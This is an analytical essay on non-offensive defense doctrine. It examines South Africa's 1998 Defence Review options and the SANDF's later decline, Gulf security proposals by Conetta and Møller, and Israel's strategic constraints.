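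On these figures the defensive force would have cost R902 million (18%) a year more than the recommended one. This is weak evidence against Møller's claim that a state can get a stronger defense for the same money by giving up offensive power, because Option 4 gave up very little of it. Option 4 had 12 more fighters and four more combat helicopters than Option 1, and the same number of submarines and corvettes. It also kept four aircraft for electronic warfare and in-flight refueling, which lets fighters strike farther away. Like the other three options, it had a mobile division, a mechanized brigade and a parachute brigade.

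Some of the extra money did go to protecting the country. Option 4 had more radar squadrons to control its airspace than Option 1, eight inshore patrol vessels instead of two, and 205 area protection units instead of 183. The army accounted for R481 million of the difference in cost and the air force for R345 million. The planners seem to have added local defenses to a fairly ordinary force without making the cuts in mobile and long-range equipment that were supposed to pay for them, so the comparison is a poor test of what a defensive army would cost.

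Option 3 came closer to such a force in some respects, since it moved resources from conventional units to territorial ones and gave up submarines, corvettes and combat helicopters. It was also the cheapest option, costing 18% less than Option 1 even though it employed more people. But it was not a good design for non-offensive defense either, because it provided no protection against chemical or biological attack and almost none against air attack. The planners warned that South Africa would have to fall back on methods that were "costly in terms of lives and territory lost." Supporters of non-offensive defense wanted to give up reach in return for a stronger defense at home, and none of the four options offered that exchange.

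### The alternative from the Project on Defense Alternatives

*Building Confidence into the Security of Southern Africa* (Conetta, Knight and Unterseher 1996), a report from the Project on Defense Alternatives, had already proposed guidelines for regional cooperation and a South African force posture meant to encourage it. It appeared in July 1996 and was revised that November, while the Defence Review was still in draft, so the government had a detailed alternative available before it chose.

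The draft described Option 4 as "purely defensive", assumed that the SANDF would fight only on South African soil, and concluded that the force would be expensive, lack mobility and be unable to eject an invader. In a separate commentary, Conetta and colleagues objected that none of these faults was typical of defensive armies, and that South Africa could have consulted Finland, Sweden and Austria about theirs. They wanted "tethered" counterattack units that would lose strength quickly outside the country.

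They found the choice of helicopters in Option 4 especially odd. The planners had cut transport helicopters and added attack helicopters, which made the rapid-deployment force more threatening to neighboring states and made it harder to move defenders around the country. In the final Review, Option 4 still had a third fewer transport helicopters and a third more combat helicopters than Option 1.

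The commentary also questioned how large a force South Africa needed. The draft planned for uncertainty in general rather than for particular enemies, and it judged that even its strongest option, with more than 100,000 troops after mobilization, could not deal with a major invasion. Conetta and colleagues asked who could mount one. Britain and France could each send perhaps 30,000 troops to another continent. Only the United States could send 500,000, and it would need a long build-up and secure bases nearby. They thought an intervention in the region by even 50,000 troops quite unlikely in the following 10 to 15 years. If one came, the smallest of the draft's four force options could inflict heavy losses on an occupying army.

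For anything larger, they recommended relying on diplomacy, because South Africa's most valuable security asset was its good standing abroad. This advice would have allowed a much smaller army, but it was risky because a country's reputation can change with one government, while military forces take years to rebuild. The planners were therefore right to keep some ability to expand. The commentary's stronger criticism was that the planners had not published the size of the threats they assumed or the warning they expected, so Parliament could not judge how large the core force had to be.

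It also criticized the draft for lacking equipment lists and total costs. The final Review included a table of equipment, but its costs still covered only combat units. The planners otherwise kept their assumptions, including that any future enemy would have sophisticated weapons, an assumption that tends to justify buying sophisticated weapons in response.

### Who wanted a conventional force

Six years later the Institute for Security Studies (2004), a research organization in Pretoria, explained the choice in a submission to Parliament's defense committee. The ANC had seen how the apartheid government used soldiers against its opponents, so it wanted a professional army that stayed out of politics and policing and prepared for conventional war instead. Most senior officers had come from the old army and worried about aging equipment, so they welcomed a policy that justified replacing it.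 Arms manufacturers also supported the policy. The institute called this "a marriage of convenience between unlikely parties."

If this account is right, inequality with the neighbors had little to do with the rejection of Option 4. The ANC was trying to protect South Africans from their own army. A conventional force met that aim and gave the officers their equipment. The neighbors, who had the most to gain from a defensive force, had no say in the decision. The institute wrote after the event and favored a change of policy, but its explanation fits the Review well. The Review predicted almost no conventional threat, yet based the whole design on conventional defense.

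The government then bought new weapons in what it called the strategic defense packages. The institute lists four corvettes, three submarines, 30 light utility helicopters, 24 trainer aircraft that could also serve as light fighters, and 28 fighters. These purchases closely followed Option 1, which had called for four corvettes, four submarines and 32 medium fighters. The Review had warned that approving a force design did not mean approving every purchase it implied. The institute thought the government had overlooked this warning.

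The packages were large for a force with no known enemy. The South African National Treasury's *Vote 21*, from the 2000 budget, shows them adding R2.8 billion to defense spending in 2000/01 and R3.9 billion in 2001/02. The Treasury's *Vote 22* of 1999 shows that the whole defense budget had been between R10 billion and R12 billion a year. About 85% of the purchase price was payable in foreign currency, so a fall in the rand would raise the cost.

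It is less clear whether the purchases broke the promise of a defensive posture. Fighters can protect South African airspace or bomb a neighbor, and submarines can guard South Africa's coast or blockade another country's. But the packages mostly benefited the navy and air force, so by Møller's definition they did little to increase South Africa's ability to conquer another country. They did leave less money for the training, maintenance and reserves that home defense depends on.

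### Lesotho, 1998

The first big test of South Africa's conduct came in August 1994, before any of these weapons arrived. A constitutional crisis removed the elected government of Lesotho, a small kingdom surrounded by South Africa, and the presidents of South Africa, Botswana and Zimbabwe agreed on a joint response that helped to restore that government. *Southern Africa exploring a peace dividend*, a briefing from the Catholic development organization CIIR, cites this as one of many joint efforts that had built confidence in the region.

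Four years later the opposition disputed an election and part of Lesotho's army mutinied. The prime minister asked for help. In September 1998, five months after South Africa's government completed the Defence Review, about 600 South African soldiers crossed the border, and troops from Botswana followed. The South Africans met more resistance than they expected, dozens of people died, and looters and arsonists destroyed much of the center of the capital, Maseru. South Africa and Botswana presented the operation as regional, but other governments and many people in Lesotho questioned their authority. *Toward a Regional Approach to Human Security*, a study of cooperation in southern Africa, counts events in Lesotho among the region's "divisive and controversial actions."

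The intervention differed from apartheid-era raids because Lesotho's prime minister had invited the troops and they didn't come to take territory. But it was the kind of mission Conetta and colleagues had advised against in 1996. They thought South Africa should keep to traditional peacekeeping, preventive deployments and humanitarian help for perhaps a decade or more, because the region had no institutions able to command a combat operation and might not be ready for South Africa to lead one.

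Lesotho also shows that a defensive posture does not always protect a much weaker neighbor. No plausible redesign of the SANDF would have kept it out of Maseru, which lies on the border, because almost any South African army, including Option 3's, could have sent six hundred soldiers with armored vehicles and a few helicopters. Lesotho therefore had to depend on South Africa's political restraint, but South Africa's promises did not clearly cover a case in which a neighbor's government asked for troops and many of its people opposed them.

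### Peace missions and the call to reopen the question

After Lesotho, most of the SANDF's foreign operations were peace missions farther north. By 2003 the South African National Treasury's *Vote 22* described the department's focus as having changed "from the role of aggressor to peacekeeping." According to the Institute for Security Studies, the Review's planners had thought that about 1,000 soldiers, with some air, naval and medical support, would be enough for peace missions. By 2004 about 3,000 were abroad, mainly in Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the government was receiving requests for more.

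The force was poorly suited to peace missions. It was designed for heavily mechanized units fighting close to their bases, with short supply lines. Peace missions needed lighter units that could travel by air or sea and stay abroad for long periods. The new fighters and submarines didn't help much, and the army, which did most of the peacekeeping, had received the least from the packages.

The institute asked Parliament to reopen the question that the Review had postponed. One of its four recommendations was an in-depth study of confidence-building defense, which it treated as another name for non-offensive defense. African states were agreeing to defend one another and planning a joint standby force, and the institute argued that armies in such a system should not frighten their partners. It also urged the government to reconsider its decision to abolish the commandos, the part-time local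 units that guarded rural areas, arguing that a territorial reserve of this kind was among the most important parts of any non-offensive defense.

The institute didn't fully resolve the conflict between wanting a non-offensive army, which fights best at home and poorly elsewhere, and wanting forces that could travel long distances. A division of labor might be possible, because light infantry with transport aircraft can keep the peace in Burundi but would have trouble defeating a well-armed national army. Conetta and colleagues had similarly said in 1996 that ordinary peacekeeping needed mostly light infantry and air transport, with no new heavy weapons. But Lesotho had shown that a very weak neighbor has reason to worry about light infantry too.

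Official policy on this point changed little. At a seminar on the next defence review, an official named Sendall said that the SANDF would "strategically adopt a defensive posture but maintain offensive operational capabilities," which was almost the same as the 1998 formula (Institute for Security Studies, *The South African Defence Review 2012*). The cabinet approved the review in March 2014. According to an Institute for Security Studies policy brief, the review gave the cost of a preferred option but no alternative force designs. In the 1990s the government had at least put a defensive option before Parliament, though it was badly designed.

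### Design or decay

The new review, the South African government's *Defence Review 2015* (2015), was mainly about rescuing the SANDF. It called the force "unsustainable" and set out five recovery milestones, each with its own budget and personnel targets. *The Military-Strategic Implications of the Decline of South Africa's Defence Capability* (de Jager, 2021) lists the problems the review identified: many main weapons were becoming obsolete at the same time, the country could not afford to run others, and the force lacked the transport to meet its existing commitments. The review recommended that the government either spend more or attempt less. By 2021 the government had still not funded the plan, and defense spending later fell to around 0.7% of GDP.

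The government continued to take on demanding missions abroad. In 2013 South African troops joined a United Nations brigade in eastern Congo with orders to attack armed groups, and South African combat helicopters helped to defeat the M23 rebels that year. In December 2023 South Africa returned as the largest contributor to a southern African mission against M23, which had recovered with support from Rwanda's army. The South African troops had no combat helicopters this time. In January 2025 M23 captured the city of Goma, and 14 South African soldiers died in the fighting around it. The rebels held the airport, so the survivors could not fly out. The regional mission ended in March, and the troops left by road through Rwanda.

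The SANDF's reach is therefore short, as non-offensive defense would require. This could be because the government chose a force that works mainly at home, or because the force has decayed. A force limited by design should still be strong inside South Africa, with trained reserves, local units that know the ground, and money for maintenance and exercises. If those have declined along with the long-range equipment, decay is the better explanation.

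Most of the evidence suggests that South Africa's defenses at home were decaying along with its reach abroad. The 1998 planners had asked for mobility, including air and sea transport, and Option 1 provided for 44 transport aircraft and 96 transport helicopters. The reserves, which were supposed to make the army look less threatening, declined early. In 2004 the Institute for Security Studies described the part-time force as "nearly non-existent," with few fully trained troops, leaders who were too old and no large exercises for years. The commandos were still in reasonable condition, but the government was disbanding them. Only 21% of the defense budget went on running costs such as fuel, spare parts and training, against a benchmark of 30%.

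The deployment to Congo supports the same conclusion. South Africa sent its army to fight rebels in Goma, more than 2,500 kilometers from Johannesburg, and sent it there again ten years later with less support. A government that meant its army to fight only near home would not have done this.

Design did play some part, since the government had promised to limit weapons with long strategic reach and chose a force with short supply lines. These decisions probably made the missions in Burundi and Congo harder than necessary. But the planners chose short supply lines because they expected few missions abroad, a forecast the institute criticized as mistaken. There is little sign that they meant the choice to reassure neighboring states.

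de Jager, a senior officer who wrote a master's thesis on the decline, blames non-offensive defense more directly. He argues that its principles entered the constitution and every later defense policy, and so prepared the way for politicians to demilitarize the country by withholding money. There is something to this. The Defence Review told legislators that South Africa had no foreseeable enemy and that poverty was a greater threat than any army. A finance minister looking for savings could hardly ask for a better argument.

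The timing and the choice of force count against him. Spending had already dropped sharply before the White Paper appeared, and most countries cut their armies when the Cold War ended. The government also rejected the only option it called defensive. By its own figures, that option cost more than the force it chose, so following the doctrine would have meant a larger budget. A government that lets its reserves collapse has abandoned the doctrine's main requirement, a strong defense at home, even if it still uses the doctrine's language.

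The cause of the weakness may not matter much now to a neighbor worried about a South African invasion, since troops without transport or spare parts are less of a threat. But the 2015 plan was meant to restore the SANDF's strength, including its mobility, and a richer or more anxious government could still pay for it. Neighbors would then have to judge a stronger army by the 1998 formula, which never specified how much offensive power was "appropriate."

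## The Persian Gulf: small rich states and an outside protector

Non-offensive defense depended on restraint by the strongest state in southern Africa, but in the Persian Gulf its supporters offered it to the weaker side, Saudi Arabia and its small neighbors. These states had oil money but far fewer soldiers than Iraq. In *Toward Defensive Restructuring in the Middle East*, Conetta, Knight and Unterseher (1991) designed forces that could resist an invasion until help arrived. The monograph came out in February 1991, the month an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The monarchies instead bought more advanced weapons and relied on the United States.

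### Money without soldiers

In 1990 Iran had about 55 million people, Iraq about 18 million and Saudi Arabia about 16 million, including foreign workers. Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates each had about two million or fewer. These five states and Saudi Arabia make up the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which they founded in 1981.

The military gap was wider. According to Conetta and colleagues, Iraq had 5,500 tanks and 485,000 ground troops, or 965,000 with the reserves it had called up. Saudi Arabia had 550 tanks and 79,000 ground troops. Kuwait's army had 16,000 troops, about one for every 30 Iraqi ground troops, not counting reserves. Iran is harder to rank because it had the largest population but had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988 with few tanks and combat aircraft.

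Saudi Arabia tried to make up for its small forces with better equipment. It spent about as much on defense as Iraq did, and although its air force was less than a third the size of Iraq's, it had roughly twice as many advanced fighters. But its regular army had only 40,000 soldiers to fill eight brigades and a Royal Guard regiment. Counting support troops, that was about 4,400 soldiers for each, compared with more than 12,500 per brigade in the US Army.

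### How the region's armies had fought

Conetta and colleagues thought the Saudis were wrong to copy NATO's approach. NATO planned to outmaneuver a moving enemy, which takes many skilled soldiers, and few armies in the Middle East or North Africa had ever done it well. When Somalia attacked Ethiopia and Iraq invaded Iran, the attackers advanced quickly and then stalled because roads were poor, supplies ran short and only part of each army had modern equipment.

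The same armies did better from prepared positions. After its offensive failed, Iraq built trenches, minefields and anti-tank obstacles, and stopped repeated Iranian counterattacks. In 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal, dug in and held off Israeli armor with anti-tank missiles and dense air defenses. They lost the advantage only when they tried to push farther into Sinai. On the Golan Heights that year, one Israeli brigade that knew the ground well withstood a heavily reinforced Syrian division for four days.

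This is good evidence that attackers in the region struggled to win wars, but weaker evidence that defenders could protect their land. In most of these wars the defender failed to expel the invader quickly, and a long stalemate followed on the defender's territory. Kuwait, unlike Iran, was too small to survive that. The Golan example also comes from Israel, whose army the monograph treats as an exception because it attacked so successfully. In 1982 it drove 25,000 Syrians out of prepared positions in less than three days.

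Iraq's defeat in Kuwait was awkward for a study that praised Iraqi fortifications. The coalition had 25 advanced aircraft for every Iraqi one. In an appendix, Conetta and colleagues attributed the defeat to 30 days of unopposed bombing, a thin line with an open flank and a lack of mobile air defenses. They thought the same line might have stopped an Iranian or Saudi attack. That seems fair, but it means a defense adequate against neighbors may fail against a superpower.

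### The Saudi design

Conetta and colleagues had in mind an Iraqi armored advance on the oil fields and cities of northeastern Saudi Arabia. The nearest army garrison was 300 kilometers away, perhaps because the royal family did not want soldiers close to the oil or the main population centers. A fast Iraqi force might have got between that garrison and the cities behind it.

Saudi Arabia had about one soldier for every 27 square kilometers, while NATO had more than two for every square kilometer in central Europe. Because the Saudi army could not hold a continuous front, Conetta and colleagues proposed "selective area defense", in which the army gives up empty desert and concentrates on the places an invader needs.

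| Area | Defenders | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Border | Sensors, minefields, obstacles and very light cavalry | Detect the invasion, judge its size and attack its scouts |
| Desert between the border and the strongholds | Helicopters that lay mines, anti-tank infantry carried by helicopter, and ground-attack aircraft | Fight short delaying battles and fall back |
| Strongholds | Infantry with anti-tank weapons, artillery and mobile air defense, with tanks operating around them | Stop the invasion and counterattack |

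Each stronghold would cover 150 to 500 square kilometers and hold 50 to 80 artillery pieces and 2,500 to 3,700 soldiers. Its guns and air-defense missiles would reach 40 to 60 kilometers beyond it, so neighboring strongholds could support each other and fire on an enemy trying to pass between them. Seven or eight strongholds would protect the region between the An Nafud desert and the Gulf coast, from Hafar al-Batin in the north to Qatif and Artawiya in the south. They would need about 17,500 to 30,000 soldiers, which Saudi Arabia could supply from its 79,000.

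The National Guard, a separate force of 35,000 that the royal family kept partly as a check on the army, would protect the artillery and handle the strongholds' supplies. This was a clever way to use poorly trained troops, and it took account of the family's fear of a coup. But it also made the army depend in wartime on a rival force that it had worked badly with in peacetime.

Like the tethered units proposed for South Africa, the tanks would depend on the strongholds, and short-range aircraft could not support them far across the border. The system would need 300 to 400 tanks, fewer than the Saudis already owned. It would also need about 500 guns and rocket launchers, somewhat more than the 420 longer-range ones they had.

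In the first days of an attack, Saudi cavalry would slow the leading Iraqi units, and the forces behind the cavalry would give up desert to gain time and inflict losses. The Iraqis would then have to attack the strongholds one by one or move past them under fire. Meanwhile, Saudi Arabia could bring up reinforcements and, if necessary, ask for help from other Gulf states, a joint Arab force, the United Nations or friendly countries farther away. Conetta and colleagues did not estimate how many days the strongholds would hold. They needed that estimate because the Gulf War coalition took about six months to get from mobilization to a ceasefire.

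### Air defense, money and Kuwait

The Saudis spent $12 billion on improving their air defenses in the 1980s. They wanted one automated network to protect their cities and army and help the smaller monarchies, but its start date kept slipping. Anthony Cordesman, an American military analyst whom Conetta and colleagues cite, doubted that the Saudis could do much more before the mid-1990s than connect their Hawk missiles properly. Conetta and colleagues recommend simpler short- and medium-range weapons close to the troops, fewer long-range Tornado bombers and more light attack aircraft. Iraq's experience in 1991 supports this advice, because Iraqi units could do little for themselves once the coalition had broken their central command.

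Conetta and colleagues expected the new posture to save money. Before the war, the Saudis had planned to buy as many as 700 American M1 Abrams tanks for at least $4 billion. Under the new posture, they would buy far fewer, upgrade old ones and spend part of the difference on artillery and anti-tank missiles. Savings are plausible, but the monograph gives no total budget for the strongholds, sensors, helicopters and training, so it doesn't show how large they would be.

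Kuwait was too small to give up ground while slowing an attacker. Its air bases were within eight minutes' flight of Iraq, and some were within range of Iraqi guns. The design for Kuwait therefore dropped the delaying battles and put three or four strongholds in the eastern third of the country, each with 70 to 80 guns and rocket launchers. In 1990 Kuwait had 72 guns in total. On the Saudi staffing figures, the strongholds would have taken between half and nearly all of the Kuwaiti army, not counting the five or six tank battalions meant to counterattack.

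Conetta and colleagues admitted that Iraq could still have conquered Kuwait by accepting the losses. They hoped the prospect of those losses would deter Iraq and that, if it didn't, the strongholds would hold the most valuable third of the country until help came. The invasion gave them some grounds for this hope, because much of the Iraqi force drove down the main highway in trucks and buses, with its tanks still on transporters, and would have been an easy target for artillery. But Kuwait put neither its army nor its air force on alert while Iraq gathered troops on the border, and better guns would not have helped much without crews in position.

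### Limits on imported weapons

Under the plan, the countries that sold weapons to the region would also change what they sold. Conetta and colleagues doubted that a total ban would work, since buyers wanted protection and sellers wanted the business. They preferred to restrict the weapons most useful for invasion and to allow, or even subsidize, the rest.

| Restrict or ban | Allow or subsidize |
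|---|---|
| Heavy and medium tanks and infantry fighting vehicles | Anti-tank and air-defense weapons for infantry or light vehicles |
| Tactical missiles with a range above 100 km | Artillery and rockets with a range under 60 km |
| Armored attack helicopters | Transport and mine-laying helicopters |
| Ground-attack aircraft and bombers with a combat radius above 800 km | Interceptors and battlefield aircraft with a combat radius under 600 km |
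| All weapons of mass destruction | Mines and equipment for laying them |

Exporters might have accepted such a list more readily than a ban, but it would have preserved Iraq's advantage in tanks, since Iraq could have kept using the thousands it already had while its neighbors could not have bought more. Its proponents replied that a defender with enough anti-tank weapons doesn't need to match an attacker's tanks. The fairness of the list therefore depends on whether the strongholds would have worked. The proponents also warned that a country refused foreign weapons might start making its own.

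### Møller's regional bargain

The monograph treats Gulf security mainly as a question of how Saudi Arabia and Kuwait should arm. Møller, who published on the Gulf's security dilemma from 1997 onward, focused more on relations among three rivals: Iran, Iraq, and Saudi Arabia with its smaller partners. *Security Models and Their Applicability to the Gulf* (Møller 2005) ranked Iran first in population and military strength before 2003, and Saudi Arabia last in both but first in wealth and friends. Any two might combine against the third, but he thought such alliances would be fragile.

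Three rivals are harder to balance than two, because three states cannot each be as strong as the other two combined. All three can still be safe if defenders have an advantage. In the simple inequality used earlier, where one unit of defenders stops three attacking units, three equal states are each safe from a joint attack as long as none keeps more than 60% of its forces for offense. The limit for two states was 75%. The Gulf's three rivals were not equal, so the weakest would have needed more restraint from the others than a 60% limit.

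Møller therefore proposed different limits for different states. Iran and Iraq would cut their tank numbers, but the monarchies would not have to. Iran would give up its submarines, and the others would promise not to acquire any. All the local states would limit long-range fighter-bombers, give up missiles with ranges above 100 kilometers and sign non-aggression treaties. Iraq would drop its territorial claims, Iran would stop supporting terrorism, and the GCC would give both a place in its meetings.

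Møller also wanted the United States to change its policy of "dual containment," which aimed to isolate both Iran and Iraq. The United States would restore normal relations first with Iran and later with Iraq, and eventually guarantee the security of all three sides. He presented this plan as a missed alternative to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but admitted that nobody would ever know whether it would have worked. The plan would have required Saddam Hussein to keep promises and American leaders to defend governments they regarded as outlaws.

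His plan addresses Iran's and Iraq's fears more directly than the monograph does, because it removes American bases from the monarchies. But it keeps the American guarantee, and defending Kuwait without a base nearby requires more ships, transport aircraft and long-range striking power than defending it with troops already there.

### What the monarchies chose

The first plan after the war was for other Arab states to protect the Gulf monarchies. On March 6, 1991, Egypt, Syria and the six GCC states agreed in the Damascus Declaration that Egyptian and Syrian troops already in the region would form the nucleus of an Arab peace force. In return, the GCC states would increase their development aid to Egypt and Syria. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition Arabs OK Plan for Gulf Security* reported that the signatories expected this force to replace American and other Western ground troops.

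The arrangement lasted about four months. Egypt had sent 38,000 troops to the war and Syria 19,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf Security Effort Falters Again as Talks Are Canceled*, but in May President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt ordered the Egyptian troops home. Diplomats thought he resented Kuwait's preference for American protection and American building contractors. Iran insisted on a part in any Gulf security system and objected to including Egypt and Syria, which have no coast on the Gulf. By July the governments had dropped the plan to station up to 30,000 Egyptian and Syrian troops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan for Gulf States Arab Force Fizzles* (1991). When the eight signatories met in January 1994, their joint statement did not mention the troops, according to MEED's *Damascus declaration supports peace talks* (1994).

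The monarchies also had their own reasons for preferring Western help. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf States Reorienting Future Security Strategy* quotes Abdullah Kabaa, a Saudi professor and sometime government adviser, as saying "it was the Americans who won the war." Many people in other Arab countries had sympathized with Saddam Hussein, which made Saudi leaders wary of Arab soldiers on their soil. American ships could protect the monarchies from offshore, where they would attract less attention. The Saudi government refused to host foreign troops of any kind, while Kuwait wanted the Americans and British to stay as long as possible.

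American protection became permanent. The United States has defense agreements with Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Oman and operates from bases in all five, according to CMENAF's *The Shaping of the Persian Gulf Security Order*. The US Fifth Fleet is based in Bahrain, and Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, has its forward headquarters in Qatar. Domestic politics kept the American presence in Saudi Arabia less visible. The Gulf monarchies still needed protection after Iraq's defeat. Dees (1991), in *Gulf Security and the Gulf Arab Contribution*, judged the six monarchies incapable of meeting the military threats around them.

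The Gulf states also bought weapons. In 1991 Saudi Arabia announced that it would double its armed forces to 250,000 within five years. It also ordered 72 American F-15 fighters, the kind of expensive long-range aircraft the monograph advised against. President George H. W. Bush had called in 1991 for restraint in arms sales to the region, but he approved the $9 billion sale in September 1992. He told aircraft workers in a speech that he had weighed their jobs along with Saudi Arabia's defense needs and Israel's military advantage (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Time reported that the heads of McDonnell Douglas, which made the plane, and five other arms companies had pressed him to move quickly.

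This was a bad sign for a trade in defensive weapons. Conetta and colleagues had hoped exporters would accept limits if they could still sell artillery, mines and air-defense missiles. But a company that builds F-15s gains nothing from being allowed to export mines. The Federation of American Scientists (1992) thought Bush's sales that September had badly eroded the postwar consensus for restraint.

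The monograph was more accurate in warning that more combat aircraft would strain Saudi Arabia's small supply of skilled people. Some years later, The Washington Institute, an American research organization, found the Saudi air force short of F-15 crews and the armed forces as a whole in decline, although defense spending had averaged $21.2 billion a year for five years. Buying the most advanced weapons hadn't given Saudi Arabia a strong independent defense, though this doesn't prove that strongholds would have worked better.

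### Can a protector be defensive?

In 1990, helping Kuwait meant moving a large army with tanks and bombers from the United States to the Gulf. This took extensive power projection (the ability to send and sustain forces far from home), and the same army could have gone on to Baghdad.

Iraq and Iran therefore had reasons to fear the protector even if the monarchies threatened nobody. American aircraft bombed Iraq several times between 1993 and 2000, and in 2003 American and British troops invaded it from Kuwait. According to Mottaghi's *The New Security Order in the Persian Gulf*, Iran's government regards American intervention as the main source of insecurity in the Gulf and wants US forces to leave. The monarchies fear that Iran would then dominate them. Gause, an American specialist on the region, has described the resulting security dilemma as "alive and well."

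Conetta (1995), in *Nonoffensive Defense and the Transformation of US Defense Posture*, argued that non-offensive defense, taken literally, is incompatible with global power because it would require the United States to give up most of its power projection and keep less than a third of its Cold War forces. But he thought a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, because America's allies and their rivals had all built their forces around its presence, and because superpowers restrain their friends as well as support them. He thought the Soviet Union's declining influence had probably contributed to Iraq's decision to invade Kuwait.

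His second answer was a conditional yes. The United States could gradually turn its expeditionary forces into "defensive support" for countries under attack. These forces would bring surveillance equipment, artillery, mines, air defense, anti-tank infantry and short-range aircraft. They would deploy quickly but depend on the host country for supplies and for most of the heavy armor needed in a counterattack. In the spider-and-web design, the United States would reinforce the host's web, and the host would supply the spider. Such a force could help defend Saudi Arabia but would have great difficulty advancing on Tehran.

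This would work best where the host had already built a strong defense of its own, which the Gulf monarchies had not done. They had little reason to build one while American protection was available, and the United States could not safely give up its heavier forces until they did. Conetta recognized at least part of this problem, since he thought the United States could already take significant steps in Europe and northeast Asia, including South Korea, but did not list the Gulf among them.

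A defense might also fail completely, which Conetta called "the Kuwait scenario." Defensive support can't recapture a country that an enemy has occupied. Embargoes might eventually force the invader out, but Conetta accepted that this could take years. He suggested that defensively armed countries could pool their tanks and aircraft for a counteroffensive, while a global agency controlled some of the transport, communications and reconnaissance they would need. In the 1991 monograph, he and his colleagues had gone further, proposing that no country should own more than 20% of the world's defensive-support forces.

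No such agency existed, so Conetta also proposed a change the United States could make on its own. American forces would first build a defensive shield, then pause for diplomacy and sanctions, and attack only if those failed. The Pentagon instead planned to move rapidly to the offensive and win a war in southwest Asia within 100 days. Conetta also wanted American aircraft to concentrate on the battlefield rather than on an enemy's leaders and industry. He argued that bombing Iraq's infrastructure had harmed civilians for little military gain and might encourage other states to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

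A pause would give diplomats time, but Iran or Iraq could not rely on it as a physical limit. The United States deployed forces to Saudi Arabia in August 1990, at first to shield against further Iraqi attacks. Five months later, after large reinforcements, the coalition used those forces to launch an offensive. Conetta's proposal depends on American self-restraint, much as South Africa's promised exclusion zones depended on South Africa's.

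### The protector in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran fired missiles at the American air base in Qatar. In September, Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, Qatar's capital. The American presence had made Qatar a target for Iran and had not protected it from Israel, an American partner.

A larger war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. It disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and on March 11 an Iranian drone set fire to oil storage tanks at the port of Salalah in Oman. Al-Mohanadi (2026) argues in *Gulf states can contain the threat from Iran and Israel* that the monarchies can build their own security system but will need support from abroad.

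Writers in the region disagree about why American protection failed to keep the monarchies out of the war. Keshk (2026), in *Iranian Policies on Arabian Gulf and Regional Security*, published by a Bahraini institute, blames a pattern of Iranian coercion since the 1979 revolution. If that is right, a less threatening posture would not have helped. A commentary in The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, notes that war came when the region had more military power than ever, and suggests that deterrence can itself cause escalation. The attack on the base in Qatar fits this second view, because Iran was answering an American attack. The fire at Salalah is harder to explain this way, since the target was an oil depot in Oman, which had often mediated between Iran and the United States.

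The strongholds proposed in 1991 would have been little use against these attacks, because Iran did not send an army across the Gulf. Dispersed short-range air defenses might have helped against drones. The most relevant proposal is probably the 100-kilometer limit on missile range in both the monograph and Møller's plan, because most large cities on the Arab side of the Gulf are more than 100 kilometers from Iran. But Iran now makes its own missiles and drones, as Conetta and colleagues had feared importers might, so foreign suppliers can no longer enforce such a limit by refusing to sell. Iran would have to agree to it, which is unlikely while American and Israeli aircraft can reach Tehran.

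## Israel and its neighbors: short distances and striking first

Israel has hardly any land it could yield while slowing an invader, whereas Saudi Arabia had enough desert to do so. Unlike the Gulf monarchies, Israel has beaten larger armies with its own soldiers, often by attacking. Non-offensive defense would require it to give up the kind of fighting it does best and to stop an invasion within a short drive of its main cities. In their 1998 UNIDIR book, Møller and colleagues debated whether Israel and its neighbors could accept this. Møller argued that they could, but Ioannis Stivachtis, Gustav Däniker and Shmuel Limone disagreed, each for different reasons.

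### Why Israel is the hard case

Israel has very little strategic depth within its pre-1967 borders, but its neighbors are exposed too. Møller notes that the capitals of Israel, Syria and Jordan all lie within 60 kilometers of the border.

Israel also depends on civilians for most of its army. In the early 1990s it had 176,000 soldiers on active duty and 430,000 reservists, who together made up 12% of the population. Møller compares Israel's strength with that of three possible sets of opponents.

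| Israel compared with | Military spending | Active troops | Troops after both sides mobilize | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 609% | 43% | 75% | 88% |
| Syria and Egypt | 187% | 21% | 39% | 52% |
| Syria, Egypt, Jordan and Iraq | 56% | 13% | 22% | 36% |

Møller thought that even Syria and Egypt together would not seriously outnumber Israel. This seems too optimistic, since the two would have two and a half times as many troops as Israel once all three countries had mobilized. He was counting on the quality of Israel's forces, but those forces had shown their quality mostly when attacking, which non-offensive defense would restrict.

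Israel's dependence on reserves helps explain why it has struck first. A surprise attack could reach its cities before the reservists joined their units. Israel can call them up early, but they are also its workforce, so it can't easily keep them in uniform for long. Its neighbors may also see an early call-up as preparation for an attack. Once Israel has mobilized, its government must choose between sending the reservists home, keeping them waiting at great economic cost, and attacking while it is ready.

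Israel attacked in June 1967. According to Møller, it feared that an Arab attack was coming, and would probably act the same way again in similar circumstances. In 1973 Egypt and Syria launched the kind of surprise attack that Israel had feared. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor to prevent a future threat. Some Israeli leaders doubted pre-emption. In May 1991 Yitzhak Rabin, who became prime minister the next year, ruled it out on practical grounds but still wanted an offensive strategy.

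*Workshop on Arms Control and Security in the Middle East III* (Lehman, Jones and colleagues, 1996) summarizes discussions among more than 80 delegates at Petra, Jordan, in December 1995. One group strongly believed that the 1967 war "need not have happened" and blamed it on missing information, misunderstandings, and ignorance of what the other side thought its security required. If they were right, better information might have prevented the war even if no country had restructured its army.

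### How far Europe was a guide

Møller admitted that the Middle East differed greatly from Cold War Europe and that common security made less obvious sense there, because one side's gain was more often the other's loss. European governments had accepted their borders by 1975, but the parties in the Middle East disagreed about whether to start from the lines of 1947, 1948 or 1967. The Palestinians could hardly gain a state except at Israel's expense. Both peoples claimed a right to the same land, including Jerusalem, so they could not simply split the difference.

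The Middle East also lacked a standing forum for negotiation like the one the European blocs had. The Arab-Israeli conflict concealed rivalries among the Arab states, such as the one between Syria and Iraq. In Europe the West was richer and less likely to attack, so it could expect to win a long war. Israel was poorer than the Arab oil producers and their allies combined, and Møller thought a long war would exhaust it economically, although it could count on American help. Both European blocs had nuclear weapons, but in the Middle East only Israel did.

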